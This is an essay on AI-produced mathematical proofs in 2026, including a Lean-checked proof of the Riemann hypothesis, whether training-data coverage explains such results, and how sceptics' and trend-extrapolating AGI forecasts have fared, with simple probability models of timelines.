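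AI produced partial results on the problem for a few months before the full proof. A team at Anthropic first asked Claude to solve it. Claude failed, but it turned to a related question and, according to Scientific American, raised the share of zeros that mathematicians can prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 AI-generated results at once, including a proof that no nontrivial zero is further than 3/8 from the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof.

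Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day, the organisations responsible for Lean announced that the proof had passed (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

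*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument. It works with weighted counts of primes such as

$$G(y)=\sum_{n\le y}\Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n}-1\right)-y\log y+(1+\gamma)\,y$$

where $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the expected growth, which leaves the deviation from it. A zero off the line would make such deviations much larger than $\sqrt y$. The hard part of the proof shows that certain combinations of these sums stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, for any small $\varepsilon$, throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes. Fairly standard analysis then rules out zeros to the right of the line, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules them out on the left.

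*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, which gives some idea of who contributed what. The argument builds on one that Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method needs multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at a point. Differentiating shows, for example, that $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times at 2. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem.

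That led to chains of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift represented one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using $\sqrt X$ lifts for a sum over numbers up to $X$, so a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

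The work took about six weeks. The first entry in Alpöge's timeline is a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so Claude probably learned of it while working on the problem, not in pretraining. If so, at least one of the parts Claude combined was not in its training data.

### Old tools or new concepts

So far, mathematicians have mostly found known tools in the proof. After a very early look, Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appears to use the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a body of theory connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought the proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50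 years.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, with Claude's help. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others. It also had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, at 29%. Zador warns that the sorting was automatic and that he is not a mathematician. Some of the breadth may also come from material the proof doesn't need. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has said most of the material is probably unnecessary. Others have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original.

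Two days after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote that no new techniques or concepts had been reported. That was true, but it was very early to judge. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's draft 265-page guide to the proof still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove in full. Until someone can explain the argument, the code could contain a new concept under a machine-generated name. The chain of $\sqrt X$ theta lifts is already a candidate for a new method, although it is built from familiar parts.

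### Fluids, points, polyhedra and networks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that the computing cost was at least about $15 million.

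The central idea here came from people. Everyone in a bitter dispute over credit agrees that the work built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, had taken the same approach to related equations. Tao (2026) explains that one starts with a flow and keeps adding small, rapidly varying corrections. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates, and then one adds the next. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work only with outside forces that were not fully smooth. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force altogether. They found an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies nearby, which Tao calls one of the expected paths.

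Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid of points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs, and some other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$, staying below $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$ once $n$ is large. An AI system disproved this in 2026. Toby Ord considers the disproof impressive because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related.

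The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about how many edges you need to travel along to get from one corner of a many-dimensional polyhedron to another. On a cube, three are always enough. The conjecture said that the number needed never grows faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. OpenAI released an AI disproof on 24 November, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The disproof passed a check by the proof-checking software Lean, but that doesn't show which of its ideas are new. In *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), written about OpenAI's October release, Huiberts complains that the company does not attribute ideas properly, although authors are supposed to say which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Without that information, outsiders have to wait for experts to work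 out what is new.

The clearest case of researchers crediting a model with the ideas behind a result concerns minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that always finds one, without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the map. The problem had been open for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the result themselves. The problem is only modestly famous, but the result matters for the coverage question because three experts understood the argument well enough to simplify it and still credited the model with the ideas.

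### Which kinds of coverage survive

Verbatim answers and near-duplicates in the training data can't explain these results. Neither can a familiar procedure applied to new values, since no procedure for these problems existed. The lowest step on the scale of coverage that could explain them is a new combination of parts that the training data covers. The unit-distance disproof even combined parts that mathematicians had not known were connected.

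A critic can argue that the Riemann hypothesis, like every other theorem, already followed logically from the training data. To explain why AI could prove this one, the critic also has to explain how a model finds a proof among everything that follows from the data. The usual explanation is that it searches and checks what it finds. Zador compares this process to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by looking further ahead than a person could.

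Searching for a proof differs from searching for a chess move in the number of options. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a mathematician can write down any statement as the next step. Even with only 100 options at each step, there would be $10^{40}$ possible 20-step arguments, far too many to try. If a model's judgement narrowed each choice to three, about 3.5 billion would remain, which a large computer could manage. Lean can check whether a step is valid but not whether it helps to complete the proof, and valid but useless steps are easy to produce. So most of the narrowing has to come from the model or from the person guiding it.

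"Deductive closure plus search and checking" therefore fits these results only if the search includes good judgement about which ideas are promising for unsolved problems. The models may well have learned that judgement from reading millions of proofs, but applying it to unsolved problems is still a strong form of generalisation. This version of the coverage explanation therefore gives critics much less reason to doubt the models, at least in mathematics.

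None of the five results clearly required a new concept, though the Riemann proof is too poorly understood to be sure. In March, Tao had said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof's breadth suggests that connections may have been enough. If they were, the many people who expected a proof to take some deep new insight overestimated the problem's difficulty as well as underestimating AI, which is Benson-Tilsen's missing update applied to the hardest problem yet.

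### Sceptics who change the test

Aaronson has little patience for such distinctions. Twenty years ago, Aaronson writes, even the most sceptical computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium Problems. Some of them now say that of course AI can do that, and name a different threshold. Aaronson asks whether the recent news would have looked like the beginning of an AI takeoff to people in 2006, answers that it obviously would have, and objects to changing the standard afterwards.

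This is fair to anyone who said that AI would never solve such problems. Their prediction was wrong, and they should trust their judgement less. But people in 2006 believed that a machine able to settle a Millennium Problem could do almost everything else too. If that turns out to be false, keeping the 2006 test means ignoring what we have learned since.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, makes a better argument, which Mowshowitz quotes. With earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Suppose a company tries 10,000 open problems and announces the 370 that it solves. The list looks astonishing, but a typical problem picked in advance would have had only a 3.7% chance of being on it. According to Yudkowsky, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades,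 as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Selection after the fact therefore can't explain why AI solved it.

People named the problem in advance, which removes one kind of selection, but another remains because the problem is in mathematics, where AI was already strongest. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. That claim doesn't cover work that can't be definitely tested, and the evidence on AI research is mixed. It is easy to test whether a training method works, but when Epoch AI asked models to invent one, they fell far short of a recent human method. Those models are older than the one behind the Riemann proof, so the comparison may soon be out of date.

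Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. The claim about AGI is right on any definition that requires a machine to do the whole job. The claim about current AI is a guess, since nobody has reported giving the same model the same computing power without Alpöge's guidance. Other results suggest that guidance is often unnecessary. According to Torres's summary of Quanta Magazine's reporting, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

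### Choosing questions and making concepts

In an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord claimed that AI had not shown the higher abilities of choosing good questions and founding new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. His view of AI's ability to prove theorems is out of date, because the interview came before the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and spanning-tree results. His claim about the other two abilities still holds, because people posed all of these questions, most of them decades ago.

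Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is a small exception. Its gain on the share of zeros was, in Anthropic's description, an "unintended byproduct" of the request to solve the main problem. When Claude couldn't answer the question it had been given, it picked one it could answer, as good researchers often do. But mathematicians had been working on that share for years, so Claude chose from an existing list, and choosing well from a list is easier than seeing that a question nobody has asked would be interesting.

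Mathematicians may be redefining their own work in the same direction. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, describes a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding. Proofs no longer serve as that proxy when a machine can supply them without the understanding. The new standard reflects a real difference in what the systems have done, though critics of AI who adopt it could be accused of moving the goalposts here too.

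Two of Benson-Tilsen's 2025 predictions for the next few years can now be provisionally assessed. The first was that language models would not produce many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. Nobody has pointed to such concepts so far, but mathematicians have had only weeks to look for them in the Riemann proof and a couple of months in the October results. The second, that models would not do insightful science unaided, has probably failed if mathematics counts as science. The spanning-tree paper reports "minimal human intellectual intervention", and an idea that settles a problem after decades is insightful by ordinary standards. The proofs don't bear on the third prediction, that models trained on 300 times less data would not match those of 2025.

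The proofs also bear on Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*. He wrote in March 2025 that the rest of it might be invalid if models solved mathematics. Philosophers, including De Toffoli and Duede (2026) in *After Math*, are already asking whether mathematics is about to be "solved" in the way people say chess and Go have been. Theorem proving is getting close to that point, but if solving mathematics includes deciding what to prove, Ruthenis's condition is not yet met.

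### Why the success may not carry over

In mathematics, an AI system can use a checker to find its errors, which is possible in few other kinds of work. One of Rubinstein's checks went through the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the Riemann proof depends, including those from the existing library. If a model had written them all and got each one right 99.9% of the time, about 1,500 would be wrong, and the chance of having no errors would be effectively zero. A checker would let the model find those errors and try again, and it would probably succeed if the statements were true. The errors would otherwise stay in and make the whole argument worthless. A long legal strategy or business plan has no such checker, so the same model with the same error rate could fail at it completely.

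Aaronson noted in November 2026 that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had. The contrast between mathematics and physics is even clearer. Five days after the Riemann announcement, a physicist on OpenAI's research staff posted an 83-page paper, written with GPT-6 Astra, that proposes a quantum theory of gravity. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), it remains unverified and contested. The theory may be right, but no program can confirm a theory of gravity, whereas independent checkers confirmed the far longer Riemann proof within a day.

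Even in mathematics, a formal check covers only what someone has translated into Lean. Torres describes a paper arguing that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. Anthropic conceded that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements meant the same as the English ones in another of its November results, on how hard certain polynomials are to compute.

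Marcus adds that Lean's mathematical library contains more than two million lines, which hundreds or thousands of people wrote over many years. Medicine and business have nothing like it, which is a good reason to expect slower progress in those fields. This may be temporary, because AI can now write formal mathematics faster than people ever did and might help build checking tools for other subjects.

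Some evidence does point to transfer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page human attempt at the same hypothesis also appeared, written in ordinary mathematical prose that no program can check directly. Within about eight hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, so the models were finding errors without an automatic checker. Finding a flaw is easier than writing a sound proof, but work without automatic checks requires that skill.

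In a field further from mathematics, OpenAI had its general-purpose GPT-6 models design new proteins to bind to chosen targets, a task usually done by specialised biology models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). At that rate, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

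This shows that the models' abilities extend well beyond formal proof. It is weaker evidence about work that can't be checked, because a laboratory test is still a check, though slower and more expensive than Lean. An 11% success rate is useful to a chemist who can test 20 designs, but not to a manager who can try only one reorganisation. It is also hard to tell how much the general-purpose models contributed without knowing how a specialised model alone would have done on the same targets.

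Ordinary office work offers the best available comparison. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Hong found that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Alpöge used an internal model that may be stronger than either. But GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm, so a model can settle a decades-old problem in computer science and still not meet a small research group's standard for its staff.

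## How much the explanation should change a forecast

An explanation of why models succeed is useful to forecasters mainly because it helps them judge when and where the trend in AI will stop. They can extend the trend without knowing its cause, just as a sailor can use tide tables without knowing why there are tides, but this works only as long as the cause keeps operating.

*My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) gives spaceflight as an example. NASA began in 1958 with 0.1% of the US federal budget. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and people were walking on the Moon by 1969. Extending that trend would have predicted Moon bases and trips to Mars, but another fortyfold rise would have taken roughly 160% of the federal budget. NASA's share soon halved instead and never recovered. A forecaster who knew that money was driving the trend could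 have foreseen this without a theory of rockets.

If training data and automatic checks drive progress in AI, forecasters should expect fast progress where both are plentiful and slower progress elsewhere. The forecasting records of both sides show how much this expectation would have helped.

### Forecasts that extended the trend

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo foresaw that companies would stop competing mainly on model size and have models work for longer before answering, using notes to themselves and teams of cooperating copies. He also foresaw an "age of the AI assistant" in 2026 and the American limits on chip sales to China, though he dated the limits two years too late.

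He was wrong about several things outside the software. He expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage, and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research. His forecast of capable agents still came true, so it didn't depend on predicting the training data correctly.

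In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo extrapolated the size of models, but for the rest he asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed. He says he was lucky to get some of the exact years right. There is also a selection effect, because people reread the 2021 scenarios that turned out to be accurate and forget the others.

*AI 2027* is a fairer test because people have followed it since it came out in 2025. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027.

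Other dates have slipped too. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic said Claude was writing 80% of the company's own code, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Anthropic also expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, which is now very close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines that forecast sceptically.

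But trend forecasts have also been too slow. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published a model of AI progress. Even its fastest version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had reached that speedup, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. They moved their forecast for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. The change depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and it is guessing that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

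### Forecasts by cautious forecasters

In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025 (Dan Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in 43 events given that chance will happen, so a single miss proves little.

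Other forecasts were also far off. Days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would settle the problem in 2035. A month earlier, Terence Tao had suggested 2050, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update old forecasts, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

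Forecasts of time horizons show a similar lag. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median forecast is about what you get by extending the pre-2024 trend, in which the figure doubled every seven months, and ignoring the acceleration since. Doubling every four months, the recent pace, would have taken the figure to 6.4 hours by December.

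Nothing suggests that these forecasters were cautious because they attributed models' success to training data, so their misses are evidence against caution in general more than against that explanation. Two of the three misses were in mathematics, where a forecaster who understood RLVR had a reason to expect faster progress.

Explanations can also mislead. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025, many people in the industry thought AI could not do significant jobs until someone solved continual learning or found another major improvement in design. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles. More data and computing power had made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to work. The obstacles may still matter for AGI, but less work depended on removing them than these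 people in the industry had thought.

### Ruthenis's predictions, one by one

Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) is the most useful sceptical forecast to score because its predictions follow from the view that models can solve only problems close to their training data. The table compares its main predictions with what had happened by December 2026.

| Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
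| **Benchmarks and mathematics** | | |
| FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier by September 2026 | Right that it would fall soon |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring nothing "paradigm-shifting" | GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that people had sought for decades | Wrong |
| Longer reasoning will not lead to mathematics being solved | AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of other results, though people still chose most of the questions | Mostly wrong |
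| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Three experts checked the spanning-tree algorithm and credited the model | Wrong |
| **Generality and usefulness** | | |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond easily checked work | Progress is fastest in programming and mathematics, and the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff | Holding up so far |
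| Models will fail outside the environments they trained in | GPT-6 Astra learned hidden games, but may have practised on similar ones | Unclear |
| Better templates will help agents only marginally with long, complex tasks | Models finish software tasks that take people a week | Wrong for checkable software |
| Models will raise productivity mostly as tools | Sales have soared, but people still direct and review much of the work | Too early to score |
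| **AGI** | | |
| AGI will need a different approach, perhaps 5 to 15 years away | Not due until 2030 at the earliest | Too early to score |

The predictions about usefulness have clearly done better than those about mathematics, partly because they are vaguer. Almost any successful product can count as a "tool". The evidence is also mixed. Anthropic's sales had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026, but Wiblin describes trials in which AI managers still struggled to run a real café and shop. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

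Ruthenis also expected other views of AI to lose support by the end of 2025, just when Claude Opus 4.5 was winning over many programmers. The explanation behind the forecast has held up better than the forecast, whose main mistake was to underestimate how far from their training data models can succeed. Someone who accepts the explanation should therefore be much less confident about which tasks models can't do.

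### Whether needing a new paradigm means a distant date

Ruthenis rejected present methods but still thought AGI might arrive in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a general argument for such dates in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). Critics say AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as big as the invention of the transformer. Alexander argues that even if they are right, there is about a one in four chance of such an advance within three years.

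The argument relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Let $T$ be the whole gap between the last big advance and the next, and $t_0$ the time that has already passed. If we are at a random point in the gap, the fraction $u=t_0/T$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within $t$ years if $T\le t_0+t$, which is the same as $u\ge t_0/(t_0+t)$. The probability of that is

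$$P(\text{next advance within }t)=1-\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}=\frac{t}{t_0+t}$$

The transformer dates from 2017, so $t_0$ is nine years. The probability reaches 25% after three years, since 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, and 50% after nine. The result depends on how big an advance AGI needs:

| Last advance of the required size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% within | 75% within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
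| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander emphasises the early dates, but the formula also gives a one in four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, the formula would have given the same median of nine years, but the next advance on Alexander's list came 34 years later. Although the delay doesn't refute the formula, which would have given a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, anyone who had planned only for the early dates would have been badly wrong.

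The assumption that we are at a random point in the gap is doubtful, because people are asking this question during an enormous boom in AI research. Alexander thinks the boom should make the next advance come sooner than the formula implies, because the additional researchers make up for the easiest ideas being gone. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen replies that the number of people doing deep, original thinking about intelligence has grown much less than the field has. Many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas, and extra people can hardly speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the last.

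The number of missing ideas matters even more. Alexander's calculation allows for one, while Benson-Tilsen expects several and suggests modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe the sum of several random waits. Suppose each idea has a constant chance of arriving each year, with a median wait of nine years. There is then a 25% chance of having one idea within about four years. If two ideas must arrive in sequence, the chance of having both reaches 25% after 12 years, and the median wait is 22 years. For three ideas, the chance reaches 25% after 22 years, and the median wait is 35 years. A critic who thinks AGI needs two or three more transformer-sized ideas can therefore accept Alexander's reasoning about each one and still expect a long wait.

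An advance also has to be turned into AGI. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says most of that time went into building bigger models, which companies now have the computing power to do quickly. He also says companies have little reason to try new paradigms while the present one is still improving. If it stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume at the old rate. This assumes that one of those proposals works. The transformer is a reason for doubt, because after nine years and a vast increase in computing power, most people still don't think it has produced AGI.

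### Weighing two scenarios

A forecaster who can't decide whether present methods are enough doesn't have to choose. Let $F_1(t)$ be the probability of AGI within $t$ years if present methods suffice, and $F_2(t)$ the probability if new ideas are needed. If $w$ is the probability that present methods suffice, then

$$P(\text{AGI within }t)=w\,F_1(t)+(1-w)\,F_2(t)$$

In this invented example, $F_1$ has the same chance of AGI every year and a median of four years. $F_2$ is the wait for two new ideas in sequence, with a median of 22 years. Counting from December 2026 gives these results:

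| Probability that present methods suffice | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 2031 |
| 70% | 36% | 2033 |
| 50% | 27% | 2036 |
| 30% | 18% | 2041 |
| 10% | 8% | 2046 |

Evidence about training data mainly changes $w$. Suppose a forecaster starts with $w$ at 50% and then sees a result that is twice as likely if new ideas are needed, such as models failing on a new kind of task until their developers add examples of it. $w$ falls to 33%, and the median moves from 2036 to about the start of 2041. An equally strong result in the other direction would move the median to 2033. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 changes less, falling from 27% to 19% in the first case and rising to 35% in the second. So an argument that moves the median by several years may make little difference to someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI arriving early.

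The median can also hide the disagreement. A forecaster who gives each scenario a 50% weight has a median of 2036, which isn't close to the median of either scenario. Giving both scenarios and the weight on each is more informative.

The weight will also change over time. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster who began with a 50% probability that present methods suffice should lower it to 34%. Abram Demski described a similarly split forecast in the 2025 dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to drop sharply after 2030, partly because spending on computing power can't keep growing so fast and partly because a lack of dramatic results by then would be evidence against present methods.

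The example is simplified because it assumes the explanation affects only $w$. If companies have to buy data for each skill, AGI could take longer even when present methods suffice, so $F_1$ should be slower too. The weight also depends on how AGI is defined. The same person could reasonably give an 80% chance that present methods are enough for most paid work and a 20% chance that they are enough for a machine that originates its own concepts.

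### Current dates and their definitions

Published forecasts differ in the same way. *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports Legg's forecast, and *"It's Soon"* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reports Demis Hassabis's. Alexander gave his own in *My AI Opinions*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI, able to do the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 |
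| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Abram Demski | July 2025 | General intelligence that rapidly improves itself without limit | About 50% by 2029 |
| Scott Alexander | June 2026 | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
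| Toby Ord | July 2026 | AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80% range from three years to over a hundred |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AI that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out | 3–10% within 10 to 15 years, median about 2075 |

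The Institute's median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance by 2050 is about 40% and the overall median is nearer 2057. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median of 2047.

The forecasts with later dates also tend to be older. Ord and the panel gave theirs before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, and Benson-Tilsen's median is from before reasoning models. In 2025, Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that what companies such as OpenAI were doing would lead to AGI by 2030, which suggests that Benson-Tilsen's view had changed little by then.

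Some forecasts have moved much more than others. In January 2025, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, or 2028 to 2030. His latest forecast implies late 2028 to late 2029, so his expected date is closer mostly because time has passed. Other forecasts have moved back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. Demski admitted to being strongly influenced by recent conversations, thinking AGI was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen but only a few years away after talking to Kokotajlo. When dates change this easily, the width of the range deserves more attention than its middle.

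### Disputing speed but not direction

Williams argued in November 2026 that sceptics should now concede part of the case. The enthusiasts, whom he affectionately calls "crazy", make three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim predicts the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Williams shares much of the scepticism about speed and scale, since predictions of the fastest transformation in history need very strong evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that progress will be slower, more uneven and more gradual than the enthusiasts expect. Sceptics have no conclusive argument even for that, he adds, so societies should take seriously the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

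This describes many sceptics well, but it doesn't give a forecaster a date, because Kokotajlo and Ord can agree on the direction and still differ by a decade. It fits Benson-Tilsen less well, who expects AGI eventually but doubts that making language models better at more tasks leads there. Carlini compares this kind of view to saying that building taller towers gets us closer to the Moon but will never get us there.

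Carlini used to believe something similar about language models. He now objects that physics explains why towers fail, while nobody has found a comparable law for language models. He therefore asks critics to name their limit in advance. In March 2025 he listed four possible limits and thought models had already partly crossed three. The fourth was that models can't produce new knowledge, which he found hard to state precisely because "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems. In that usual sense, models crossed the fourth limit in 2026. Critics who still dispute the direction need a stricter limit, and Benson-Tilsen's prediction about new mathematical concepts provides one that models have not yet clearly crossed.
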